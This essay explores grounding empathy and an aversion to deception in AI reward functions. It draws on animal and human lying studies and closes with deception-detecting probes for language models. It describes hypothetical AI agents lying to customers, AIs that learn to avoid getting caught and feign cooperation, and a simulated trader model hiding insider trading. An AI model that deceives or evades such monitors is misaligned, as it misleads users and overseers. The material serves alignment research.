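Early experiments found that rats trained to press a lever for food pressed it less while another rat received shocks, according to the review *The role of the prefrontal cortex in social interactions of animal models*. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020) tested whether rats would also change which lever they pressed.

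Each rat could press either of two levers for one sucrose pellet, but one lever took about twice as much force. After finding out which lever a rat preferred, the researchers set that lever to also give its cage mate next door a one-second shock. Over the next three days, nine of the 24 rats reliably switched away from that lever, pressing it 25 to 80 per cent less than before. Only one of 14 rats switched when neither lever gave shocks. In a third group, eight victims received the same series of shocks as the victims of rats that had switched strongly, but at times unrelated to the lever presses. They froze and called about as much as the other victims, but none of their eight neighbours switched levers.

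The rats evidently connected a particular lever with its effect on their neighbour. But they would do the same if they found the neighbour's cries unpleasant, as they might avoid a lever that set off a loud buzzer. Random shocks would not change their preference, because neither lever would make the cries more likely. Byrnes accepts a similar explanation for rats that help each other. He suggests that a happy squeak might directly trigger reward, without the rat simulating the other's feelings.

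Two further results are consistent with Byrnes's circuit but can also be explained without it. All the rats in the main experiment had received four shocks themselves, and Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues found that this experience increased their avoidance. The predictor Byrnes describes has to learn from the animal's own pain, but a rat could also have learned to dislike cries by connecting its own cries with shocks. Temporarily inactivating the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that responds both to a rat's own pain and to another's distress, reduced the avoidance. Byrnes guesses that the predictor for other people's feelings is in this region or the nearby medial prefrontal cortex, but a rat that had learned to dislike cries might need the same region.

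*Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress* reports that rats pressed a lever less often, and more slowly, after a sound signalling that the press could shock another rat. They held back before hearing any cry, so a simple reflex to cries can't explain this, although a learned link between the signal and the cries could. They held back even more when the signal was for a shock to themselves. It would be better evidence for Byrnes's circuit if a rat avoided causing pain it could infer but not hear, see or smell.

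Enough food could also outweigh the rats' aversion. They gave up a harmful lever that gave two pellets for a harmless one that gave one, but kept pressing the harmful lever when it gave three. *Exploring rodent prosociality* describes a later version by Hess and colleagues, in which the only way to get food was to shock the other rat. Female rats delivered more shocks than males, though Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues had found no such difference. An agent with an innate aversion to harm might similarly cause harm whenever the other rewards were large enough.

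### Pretend attacks and real cries

A person who recoils from stabbing a boy may be reacting to the boy's suffering or to the act of stabbing (Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman, 2014). In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) tried to separate the two reactions by removing the suffering. They divided 108 people into three groups. One group carried out five pretend attacks that everyone knew were harmless, such as hitting an actor's padded shin with a hammer, firing a replica gun into his face and smacking a baby doll against a table. Another group watched someone else carry out the attacks. The third group made similar movements that weren't attacks, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with a rubber knife.

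The researchers measured the resistance of people's blood vessels to blood flow. This resistance increases under some kinds of stress. Just before the action, it rose by an average of 75 units in people about to attack, 34 in those about to watch and 29 in the harmless group. Concern for the victim alone should have affected attackers and watchers similarly, because the actor appeared to suffer equally in both cases. Cushman and colleagues concluded that people are also averse to the action itself.

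The experiment has weaknesses. Technical problems and errors removed 33 people from the physiological analysis, and the people who watched reported feeling as bad as those who attacked. Attacking a stranger may also be more embarrassing than watching. *Simulating Moral Actions* found that people in realistic simulations were more willing to harm one person to save several than their answers to written dilemmas suggested. One possible explanation in the paper is that seeing victims die matters more to people than performing a harmful act, which would be evidence that aversion to the act isn't dominant.

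The circuit in the pseudocode does not distinguish between causing pain and watching it, but the value function could learn this distinction from the rewards the circuit produces. If hitting people has often led to their distress, the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant, even when the weapon is a rubber knife or the target is a doll and no one would be hurt. Cushman and colleagues point out that such an aversion might not extend to signing a torture order or pressing a button to release a bomb. Both actions cause harm, but neither looks or feels like an attack.

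The idea that people learn to dislike harmful actions from their victims' distress comes from the psychologist James Blair. In 1995 he proposed an innate "violence inhibition mechanism", partly inspired by animals that stop attacking when a defeated rival submits. *The Psychopath*, a book review in Metapsychology, explains that many mammals are supposed to share a mechanism that makes the distress of their own species unpleasant. According to *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*, a person would then have to associate the thought of hitting with something unpleasant, such as the victim's distress, to learn that hitting is bad.

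Blair thought psychopaths lack a working mechanism of this kind. In 1995 he compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten other offenders and found that the psychopaths did not distinguish harmful acts from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl challenged this evidence in 2012. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them how many of the acts other people considered wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to pick out those acts. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than those with lower scores.

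The philosopher Shaun Nichols raised a different objection in 2002. Earthquake victims' distress upsets people, but nobody concludes that the earthquake did something morally wrong. A mechanism that responds to distress can therefore make suffering seem bad without identifying a wrongdoer. Blair's own account also changed. *Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy* (Blair, 2005) compared the mechanism with three rival models, including one based on a lack of fear. In *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy*, Blair proposed that the amygdala links harmful actions with their victims' distress.

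Both objections concern moral judgment and psychopathy, and neither settles whether distress cries are innately unpleasant. If they are, a predictor trained on cries could learn the concept "someone is in pain" much as it learns "spider", and the girl would not need to simulate her brother's feelings. Cries would provide examples of someone else's injury triggering the alarm, which her own pain cannot provide.

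This is a simpler explanation of the rat results and perhaps of the human ones. Byrnes's circuit is more useful for explaining responses to feelings with no distinctive look or sound, such as quiet disappointment, and the same mechanism also explains spite. None of these experiments tested those advantages.

### Enemies and dehumanisation

Other innate circuits would set the friend-or-enemy variable. Byrnes hasn't worked out how, but suggests that a person shifts towards "friend" when good things happen around them. A study in *Psychological Science*, described by USC Dornsife, gives this some support. People came to care more about someone whose happiness had become linked with their own rewards, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. The same process might work in reverse if an artificial agent kept losing rewards because of certain people. The agent could come to treat a customer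 who complained a lot as an enemy and find her distress rewarding.

One commenter asked Byrnes why people sometimes feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier. He replied that the variable can flip within a second or two, depending on which aspect of a person someone is thinking about. This is possible, but a variable that flips so easily can fit almost any reaction unless someone measures it independently.

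Dehumanisation can occur without the variable turning negative. The circuit produces no reward if the girl ignores the victim, or thinks of him in a way that doesn't register as thinking of a person, for instance as an automaton. It responds weakly if he seems unimportant, and doesn't respond to his suffering if she believes he is fine. The idea that empathy requires first recognising someone as a person has some independent support. Fiske (2009) argues in *From Dehumanization and Objectification, to Rehumanization* that people have to see a mind in someone before they can empathise.

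Sympathy Reward also gives people a motive to dehumanise. Suppose a friend's suffering lowers the girl's reward by 0.8, and the effort of helping him would lower it by 0.3. She ends up at −0.3 if she helps and at 0 if she looks away. She could get the same relief by persuading herself that he deserved to suffer or was exaggerating. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to suffering friends than that they look away. He suggests that anxiety forces some of their attention back to the problem, and that love and the wish to look compassionate also help.

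The arithmetic doesn't require the hostile, negative setting, so a designer could remove it by changing one line of the pseudocode to keep the variable from dropping below zero. Byrnes does not want to copy every human drive into AGI. He also hasn't found evidence either way on whether rats pursue spite in a flexible, planned way, so compassion might exist in nature without that kind of spite.

However, a minimum of zero would remove only the pleasure taken in an enemy's pain, leaving the agent indifferent to enemies. The designer would need a positive minimum to make their pain unpleasant. Even then, the agent could look away from a victim or decide that he was unimportant. It could also hurt someone for a large enough reward, as the rats did for three pellets. And people could exploit a permanently friendly agent by pretending to be upset, though Byrnes notes that they already have this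 incentive with anyone who cares about them.

An artificial agent would also need a substitute for pain. The email agent's own displeasure might come only from lost sales, and its concept of a lost sale may have little in common with its concept of a scalded hand. In that case, its predictor would have learned nothing useful about a customer's burns, and removing the hostile setting would make no difference.

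### Where suffering and harm come apart

On one common philosophical account, an action harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Byrnes's circuit responds to how a person seems to feel, whatever the cause, and doesn't compare her state with what it would otherwise have been. An earthquake victim can therefore trigger it as strongly as an assault victim. The circuit also represents only the person who suffers, whereas Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* that moral judgment involves two perceived minds, an agent who acts intentionally and a patient who suffers.

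This is an advantage when harm comes from doing nothing. Suppose the email agent learns that one in every 5,000 kettles has a loose handle. The shop has sold 20,000 of them, so about four customers will scald themselves if nobody warns them. An aversion to violent-looking actions wouldn't stop the agent from staying silent. With Byrnes's circuit, imagining a scalded customer would be just as unpleasant whether the agent had caused the accident or failed to prevent it. Cushman and Young (2011) suggest that people judge harmful actions more harshly than omissions because they see the person who acts as having caused and intended the harm, but the circuit includes no judgment of cause or intent.

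But the agent has to imagine the customer for the circuit to respond. It could instead represent the same facts as "four expected returns", which would not trigger the signal for thinking of a person. The circuit can respond now to a burn that will happen next month because the agent is thinking about the burn now, but a statistic may never prompt such a thought. Byrnes, discussing why one vivid victim moves people more than a large number, describes a news story about a distant earthquake as several steps removed from the signals that train the circuit.

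Physical distance may have a similar effect. *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* tested this with a machine that appeared to crush ladybirds but killed none. Someone who kills an insect remotely can still picture the victim, whereas nobody yet knows who the four kettle customers will be.

The circuit makes the opposite mistake with painful treatment. A vaccination makes a child cry, so the circuit penalises it, although it leaves him better off. A doctor can still choose to vaccinate if her value function gives enough weight to his later health. But she may not think about both his crying and his later health, because the crying is vivid and the illness he avoids never happens. Byrnes points out more generally that sympathy can lead people to relieve a friend's distress now in a way that leaves him worse off later.

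The circuit can also favour acts that many people would consider harmful. It gives people some impulse to slip a harmless antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to put him into a machine that gives him pleasant experiences, even if he has refused both. Byrnes thinks people mostly resist these impulses because another drive makes them care what their friend would think. The circuit can also produce false alarms, as when someone feels sorry for a teddy bear.

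Harm that the victim never feels is the hardest case. If the agent overcharged each of 20,000 customers by a pound and nobody noticed, it would have taken £20,000 without causing any distress for it to simulate. It could imagine how angry they would be if they found out, but would have no particular reason to. Byrnes says social instincts can't react directly to what another person sees or thinks, because the Steering Subsystem can interpret only innate signals such as pain and arousal.

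A false belief is not one of those signals. When the agent tells a customer that her parcel left this morning, she feels relieved whether or not it did. Sympathy Reward would therefore make a false assurance pleasant to give, and more pleasant than the truth if the truth would disappoint her.

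## What could trigger an aversion to deception

Sympathy can reward a comforting lie, so an aversion to deception needs a trigger that responds to the false belief, or at least to something that usually accompanies it. Which signals would be good enough depends on what counts as deception.

### Defining deception

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that one knows or thinks is false. Lying is telling another person something one thinks is false, intending that person to believe it. A statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it, but an attempt to deceive counts as deception only if it succeeds. People can also deceive without words, for example by packing a bag to make a thief think their house will be empty.

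A lie can even turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade, whom he believes to be somewhere else, is hiding in the cemetery. By chance the comrade is there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving anyone about where the comrade is. Someone can also deceive without lying. Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks. That is true, but she also went out with him last night, so her answer deceives her boyfriend.

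An honest mistake isn't deception, because the speaker believes what she says. A novel isn't either, unless the novelist wants readers to take it for fact. Withholding information is deception only if the aim is to produce or maintain a false belief, so a doctor can keep a patient's secret without deceiving anyone. Philosophers dispute some of these boundaries. Some think a person can deceive by accident, and others think a person can lie without hoping to be believed.

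A programmer needs a definition of deception that applies to software. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates one that Ward and colleagues proposed the same year, based on how agents would behave if circumstances were different. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the opposite. It intends an outcome if it chose its policy to bring that outcome about, so it would accept another policy if the outcome were certain anyway. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it.

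Their example is a game between a signaller and an opponent. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the opponent then decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The opponent gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. Since most signallers are strong, the opponent does well to attack only those that retreat. A weak signaller then gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating, so it defends.

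When the signaller is weak, defending is deception. The opponent holds back as it would if it had seen strength, and it would have attacked if it had seen weakness, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller defends to prevent an attack, because it would rather retreat and collect 3 points if the opponent were certain not to attack. The signaller doesn't believe that it is strong.

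This definition is slightly broader than the traditional one, because S need only lack the belief that the statement is true. A chatbot that said whatever would please a user, with no view on whether it was true, could therefore deceive. The definition is also narrower in one respect. By this test, a customer who would wait for her parcel whatever she heard has no belief about whether it has left, so the agent can't deceive her about it.

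Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks for deception in every possible setting of such a game. The program can do this because it has the complete rules and both players' policies, and they warn that the method may become impractical in larger problems. While the agent is still planning its email, the customer hasn't read anything, so the trigger for an aversion would also have to respond to a belief that the agent only intends her to have.

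### Why deception is harder to ground than harm

Harm often comes with a feeling, and the circuit Byrnes proposes for reading other people's feelings could detect that feeling. But deception is a relation between what the speaker believes and what she wants the listener to believe. According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the Steering Subsystem can't react directly to anyone's beliefs.

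A person's own experience is less useful with deception than with pain, because being deceived has no distinctive feeling until the person finds out. A predictor could learn from the anger that follows, but the person may not find out for weeks, or ever.

A hardwired detector could still provide a ground-truth signal if liars gave themselves away by their faces or voices. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 papers and reports in which 24,483 people judged, without special equipment or training, whether others were lying. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 47 per cent of the lies but mistook 39 per cent of the true statements for lies. If one statement in a hundred were a lie, judges like these would make 47 correct accusations and 3,861 false ones in every 10,000 statements.

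In 2014, Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues reported evidence that people detect lies better unconsciously than consciously. They found that pictures of liars automatically brought words such as "dishonest" to mind. But Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg reanalysed the data in 2015 and found that these automatic reactions classified individual liars and truth-tellers at about chance. An earlier review by DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 possible signs of lying and found that most had little or no connection with it. Serious lies might be easier to recognise than the mostly trivial ones told in laboratories, but nothing in this research suggests a reliable signal that a fixed circuit could use.

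Unlike these judges, the email agent doesn't have to infer deception from a face. Its world-model already represents both the delayed parcel and the belief the agent wants the customer to have, but the Steering Subsystem has no innate way to read that information.

### Five substitute signals

The brain might therefore rely on feelings that often accompany deception. One way to test this idea is to see how each feeling would respond to five cases:

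- **Harmful lie:** the email agent tells a customer that her kettle is safe when it knows the handle is loose. She scalds herself and finds out.
- **Kind lie:** Teresa asks her husband Jacobo whether her new dress looks good. He thinks it is ugly and says yes. (Linguists put this case to people in Ecuador.)
- **Poker bluff:** a player with a weak hand raises, and her opponent folds.
- **Misleading truth:** a customer asks whether her parcel has left, and the agent replies that the courier collected from the warehouse this morning. The courier did, but left her parcel behind.
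- **Undiscoverable lie:** the agent says that the parcel has left. The customer can't track it, and it arrives in good time.

All five are deception under the traditional definition. Most people would still not want an aversion to deception to apply to the bluff, because the players have agreed to a game that allows bluffing. People disagree about whether it should apply to the lie told out of kindness.

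| Signal | Harmful lie | Kind lie | Poker bluff | Misleading truth | Undiscoverable lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined anger of the deceived | Penalty | Small penalty | Small penalty, wrongly | Penalty if the speaker imagines discovery | Usually missed |
| Loss of approval | Penalty | Often a reward | None, or a reward | Small penalty | Small penalty |
| Expected punishment | Penalty if discovery is likely | None | None | Usually missed | Missed |
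| Sympathy | Penalty | Reward | Penalty, wrongly | Missed unless it causes distress | Missed, or a reward |
| Strain of keeping a story straight | Small penalty | Small penalty | Penalty, wrongly | Usually missed | Small penalty that fades with practice |

**Imagined anger.** Anger is a feeling, so Byrnes's circuit could respond to it. But the customer isn't angry when she reads the false reply. She is relieved, and the agent has to imagine a later moment to get any penalty. Suppose that her relief is worth 0.5 to the agent, that her annoyance at an honest report of the delay would cost it 0.6, and that her anger at discovering the lie would cost 0.9. If the agent pictures the discovery a fraction q of the time and her relief otherwise, the lie is worth:

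0.5(1 − q) − 0.9q = 0.5 − 1.4q

This falls below −0.6, the value of honesty, only when q is above about 0.79. The agent would have to imagine the customer finding out nearly four times in five, although a customer who can't track her parcel almost never will. Imagined anger also depends on blame rather than deception. A customer may be furious about an honest mistake, and a poker player may be annoyed at losing to a fair bluff.

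**Loss of approval.** Byrnes calls the pleasure or displeasure of sensing that other people feel good or bad about you or your actions "Approval Reward". Deceivers can feel this displeasure when the person they deceived is angry, or when they sense disapproval from a bystander or from someone they admire who isn't there. Byrnes doesn't think evolution needed a separate circuit for it. The circuit behind compassion responds especially strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. A child whose circuit keeps responding at such moments learns to want people to be pleased with her in particular.

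This is the most promising of the five signals for lies that nobody discovers, because people can feel approval just by imagining it. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes guesses that some people imagine how they look to others 10,000 times a day, and get a faint reward each time. He thinks this is where pride comes from. Someone whose friends admire honesty may feel proud when she types an awkward truth alone at her keyboard, and uncomfortable when she types a lie. Knowing that nobody will find out needn't remove the discomfort, just as knowing that a spider is sealed in a box needn't remove the fear of sitting on the box. However, Byrnes expects the effect to be small in some cases.

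Approval also gives people reasons to deceive. Byrnes lists sugar-coating, flattery and lying among its effects, along with taking credit and avoiding blame. Someone who wants to impress a friend tomorrow can plan a lie. What earns approval also depends on whom one admires, so a swindler whose friends prize a clever swindle would be proud of it. Approval could make someone averse to lying if she expects people she respects to despise it, but she would have to learn the concept of a lie some other way.

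**Expected punishment.** An AI could learn to avoid getting caught, like a child who sees people punished only for the lies they are caught in. Byrnes expects this from any "behaviorist" reward function, meaning one that depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. People's difficulty in detecting lies makes the problem worse. If listeners punished every speaker whose manner made them suspicious, at Bond and DePaulo's rates they would punish 47 per cent of lies and 39 per cent of truths. With a penalty of 10 each time, the average penalty would be only 0.8 higher for lying than for telling the truth, so any lie that gained the speaker more than 0.8 would still be worth telling.

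Listeners detect lies better when they wait for evidence. In 2002 Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students how they had discovered a lie in real life. Most had learned the truth later from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and hardly any had relied only on the liar's behaviour at the time. Punishment therefore tends to come long after the lie, and mainly for lies that leave evidence. A misleading but true statement is safer for the speaker, who can always say that her words were accurate.

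**Sympathy** penalises the lie about the kettle if the agent imagines the burn. In the other cases, its effect depends on how the listener feels. It rewards Jacobo's answer because Teresa is happy with it. At poker, it penalises a legitimate bluff because the loser is disappointed, and it would penalise an honest win just as much.

**Strain.** A liar has to suppress the truth, invent an alternative and remember it. Kristina Suchotzki and colleagues combined 114 reaction-time studies in 2017, with 3,307 participants, and found that people took longer to lie than to tell the truth, by about one standard deviation, which is a large difference. Unlike the other signals, mental effort doesn't depend on how anyone else feels, and it is present even if nobody discovers the lie. But mental arithmetic, speaking a foreign language and keeping a straight face at poker also take effort. Practice makes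 lying easier, so the signal would be weakest in habitual liars. Mary didn't have to invent anything. For a text-generating AI, writing a false sentence might take no more effort than writing a true one.

Combining the signals would catch more lies, but anger, punishment and sympathy tend to miss the same ones, because all three depend on someone finding out or getting hurt, or at least on the liar imagining it.

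A designer could instead stop an agent from caring about its influence on others. Sahbane and colleagues tried this by cutting the link between the signaller's action and the opponent's decision during training. In the game of strong and weak signallers, the agent learned to be honest. In another game, the signaller saw a number and earned points only by getting the other player to bet on a number. A bet on the true number usually earned the signaller the most points, but a tenth of the time a bet on a false one earned more. Without influence over the other player's bet, the signaller had nothing to learn from, so the method prevented teaching as well as deception. Training that rejected only deceptive policies found the best honest policy in both games, but it relied on the program that already recognised deception.

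### Lies that nobody can check

If people avoided lying only because of fear or sympathy, they would lie freely when a lie was profitable and undetectable and harmed no one they could picture. In an experiment published in 2013, Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi had 389 students in Switzerland each roll a die in private and report the result. A report of one to five paid that many francs, and a six paid nothing.

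If all the students had been honest, about 16.7 per cent would have reported each number, but 35 per cent reported a five and only 6.4 per cent a six. A six earned nothing, so the students who reported one were probably honest. They make up about 39 per cent of the number expected to roll one, which suggests that about 39 per cent of all the students were fully honest. A four was reported by 27 per cent. Some of them must have lied yet earned a franc less than if they had reported a five, perhaps because a four looks less suspicious.

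In 2019, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined data from 90 studies of this kind, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the payment 500-fold or repeating the task up to 50 times made little difference. Abeler and colleagues tested many possible explanations against these data and new experiments of their own, and concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

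The wish to look honest could come from Approval Reward, because the researchers still see each report and can guess that many fives are false. The researchers were more distant in a 2014 study by Abeler, Anke Becker and Armin Falk, who telephoned German households and asked people to toss a coin at home and report the result. People received 15 euros for reporting one side and nothing for the other. Slightly fewer than half reported the side that paid, so the group as a whole showed no sign of lying. But they were talking to an interviewer, and some may have worried about seeming greedy.

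Lying in these tasks takes money only from a research budget. In Uri Gneezy's 2005 experiment, a lie could cost another player money. A sender knew how two options would divide some money between the sender and a receiver. The receiver didn't know the amounts, but had to choose an option after reading the sender's message about which one would earn the receiver more. The receiver would never learn whether the message was true. In a comparison game, other people chose the division themselves without sending a message, so they had no need to lie.

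| Gain to the sender | Loss to the receiver | Senders who lied | People who took the money when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

People were much less willing to take the money when they had to lie for it. Selfishness and sympathy can't explain that difference, because each player's possible payoffs were the same in both games. Senders also lied less when the lie did more damage, which Gneezy took as evidence that people weigh a lie's consequences.

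Judging by the last two columns, 55, 40 and 58 per cent of the people who would take the money would lie for it. In 2009, Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik argued that these figures are compatible with a simpler interpretation, that some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result. Their own experiments couldn't rule this out either, although their participants behaved quite differently from Gneezy's.

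In 2012 Sanjiv Erat and Gneezy tested lies that would benefit both players. About a third of senders told the truth even when a lie would have earned each player an extra $10. This seems to be aversion to the lie itself, since the lie would have hurt nobody. But some senders may have expected the receiver to distrust them. Matthias Sutter had found in 2009 that some people in a similar game told the truth because they expected the receiver not to believe it. Those senders were trying to deceive with a true statement, but they would have been classed as honest if researchers had counted only false messages as deception.

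In 2016, Neil Garrett, Stephanie Lazzaro, Dan Ariely and Tali Sharot looked for a bodily basis for the aversion. They had 80 people advise a partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies. When exaggerating earned the advisers more, they exaggerated more and more as the task went on. Brain scans of 25 of them showed that the amygdala's response to dishonesty shrank over the same period, and a larger drop predicted a larger increase in dishonesty the next time.

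One interpretation is that an unpleasant feeling restrains people from lying and wears off with repetition. However, the amygdala also responds to novelty and to many kinds of emotion, so its activity can't show that the feeling was an aversion to lying. The scans also can't show that the fading response caused the growth in dishonesty. Abeler and colleagues, by contrast, found that honesty changes little over repeated reports. The tasks may explain the difference, because people can raise their estimate of a jar's contents by a pound at a time and still feel that they are estimating, whereas someone who rolled a two and reports a five has plainly lied.

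### Innate aversion, learned norm or both

The strongest evidence for an innate aversion to lying is that people are often honest even when the obvious reasons for honesty are missing. Many people truthfully report a die roll that nobody else saw, even when it earns them nothing, and some refuse to tell a lie that would make everyone richer. A learned fear of getting caught should weaken after dozens of chances to lie without punishment, yet honesty in the reporting tasks persists.

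But the participants in all these experiments had spent years hearing that lying is wrong, and young children behave differently. Researchers often tell a child not to peek at a hidden toy, leave her alone with it, and later ask whether she peeked. Two-year-olds who peeked usually admit it, and most four-year-olds who peeked deny it. In 2015, Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues found evidence that the younger children are honest because they don't know how to deceive, rather than because they have an innate dislike of it. They chose three-year-olds who had not yet deceived anyone in a hiding game with prizes, and taught some of them to understand other people's beliefs. Those children then began to deceive their opponent.

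Culture also affects which lies people tell and condemn. In 2016 Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz gave a die-rolling task to 2,568 young people in 23 countries. People cheated more in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud. We can't tell from this correlation which causes which, but it fits the idea that people learn how much dishonesty is normal. Kang Lee and colleagues reported in 1997 that Chinese and Canadian children aged seven to eleven disapproved of lying about a misdeed, but the Chinese children were more tolerant of a child who denied doing a good deed, which in China can count as modesty.

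An innate aversion to lying might be expected to act before people have time to think. In 2019, Nils Köbis and colleagues combined the results of experiments in which researchers hurried people or tired them out. People forced to rely on intuition lied more when the lie harmed nobody in particular, but relying on intuition made no reliable difference when the lie harmed a specific person. Sympathy might explain why the victim matters. A general dislike of lying should have discouraged lying in both cases, unless the temptation of the money acted even faster.

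The evidence for a learned norm also has weaknesses. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that students stopped cheating after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, which we would expect if honesty depended on remembering a rule. When many laboratories repeated the experiment together in 2018, the reminder had no effect. This removes one of the better-known pieces of evidence for the learned explanation but doesn't refute it, because adults hardly need reminding that cheating is wrong. Cultural differences are also compatible with an innate aversion that each society strengthens or suppresses.

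A learned norm combined with innate social drives explains more of the results. On this view, children learn from other people what a lie is and which lies are shameful, and Approval Reward makes the thought of telling one unpleasant, even in private. This would explain honest reports of private die rolls, the wish to look honest as well as be honest, and the differences between countries, without requiring an innate detector for deception. The weakness of this explanation is its flexibility, since approval could support honesty in one group and fraud in another. Nobody has tested it by measuring approval independently and using that to predict who will lie.

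The limits of people's discomfort with deception look more like those of a rule that parents teach than those of an innate aversion, though experiments on adults can't rule out an innate aversion to lying as well. In 2017, Todd Rogers and colleagues studied negotiators who misled others with true statements. Many preferred this to lying, and they tended to defend themselves by pointing out that they had told the truth. The people they had misled judged them much more harshly than they judged themselves. An AI that acquired its aversion in the same way might refuse to write that an unsent parcel had left, and instead mislead the customer by writing that the courier had come that morning.

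## Connecting a trained deception detector to the reward

The programmers of the shop's email agent know which parcels have left the warehouse, so they can collect misleading replies, including the technically true one about the courier, and label them as deceptive whether or not a customer complained. A child, by contrast, learns to dislike lying from how people react when they notice a lie. Unlike genes, the programmers can also wait until the agent has learned what deception is before looking for the concept.

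### Fitting the probe

The programmers first let the world-model form. They then run the agent on the labelled replies and record its internal activity during each one. The activity at one layer of a network is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, written h. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on such activity, turns the list into a single score:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of the numbers after each is multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts that sum up or down. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88 and −2 gives 0.12. The score p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the reply is deceptive.

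Each labelled example adjusts the weights by Δw = η(y − p)h, where η is the learning rate and y is 1 for a deceptive reply and 0 for an honest one. The girl learned to fear spiders by almost the same rule, but her predictor was trained with an alarm from her brainstem, while the probe is trained with a label from a person.

The programmers then subtract the score from the agent's reward:

r = r_task − λp

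The term r_task is the reward for doing the job, such as completing a sale. The number λ sets the penalty for a reply that the probe scores as certainly deceptive.

Suppose a deceptive plan is worth 10 to the agent, an honest one is worth 7, and the penalty weight λ is 8. If the probe gives the honest plan a score of 0 and the deceptive plan a score of p, the agent prefers the honest plan only if 10 − 8p is less than 7, which means p must exceed 0.375. If the probe instead gives the honest plan 0.2, that plan's value drops to 5.4, and p must exceed 0.575. In both cases, the deceptive plan's score must be more than 0.375 higher than the honest plan's, which is the extra 3 points from deception divided by λ.

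A larger λ reduces the difference required. At λ = 30, a difference of just over 0.1 is enough. But an honest reply with a score of 0.3 would be worth 7 − 9 = −2, and the agent would do better to send nothing. A heavy penalty therefore requires a probe that rarely gives honest replies such high scores.

### Rewards that see only behaviour

Byrnes wants rewards to depend on thoughts because of a problem he describes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. If a reward function can only penalise the lies it detects, then "negative reward for lying", which sounds like a good idea, is the same thing as "negative reward for getting caught lying", which sounds like a bad one.

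If the shop deducted 8 points for each lie that a customer reported, and customers reported a fraction c of lies, lying would earn 10 − 8c on average. This is the earlier formula with c in place of p, so using a probe changes the evidence behind the penalty but not the structure of the incentive. When customers can't track their parcels, c falls almost to zero, but a probe that reads the agent's world-model can still give a lie a high score. Any lies the probe misses would again go unpenalized.

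In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes illustrates the difference with an all-powerful being who offers him secret deals. On the first day, he could save 100,000 people from HIV by letting a speck of dust land in a distant alien's eye. By the tenth, he could destroy a planet of happy aliens to get his spouse a bubble tea. He would accept the first deal and refuse the last, although nobody would find out about either. An AI trained only on its visible behaviour would be in a similar position whenever it could break a rule unnoticed, and each success would teach it that doing so is rewarded. Byrnes expects such training to lead eventually to an AI that pretends to cooperate while it waits for a chance to do something much worse. This prediction is about agents that get their abilities mostly from reward, and nobody has built a brain-like one to test it on.

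### How well probes detect deception in language models

The available evidence comes from language models. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the best-known probe in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Goldowsky-Dill's team feeds a model the same true statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be honest and once after telling it to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases using the model's activity. It ignores the last five tokens (words or pieces of words), so it can't rely on how the statement ends.

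The probe achieved an AUROC above 0.96 on harder material, such as a simulated trader hiding its use of inside information. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

A penalty depends on the detector's threshold as well as on how well the detector ranks deceptive replies above honest ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies at a threshold that should flag 1 per cent of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an apparent mismatch between the published method and the released code, which set the threshold from single tokens instead of whole replies. They could reproduce the reported figure only by copying this mismatch. When they corrected it, the share of deceptive replies caught in a role-playing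 dataset fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

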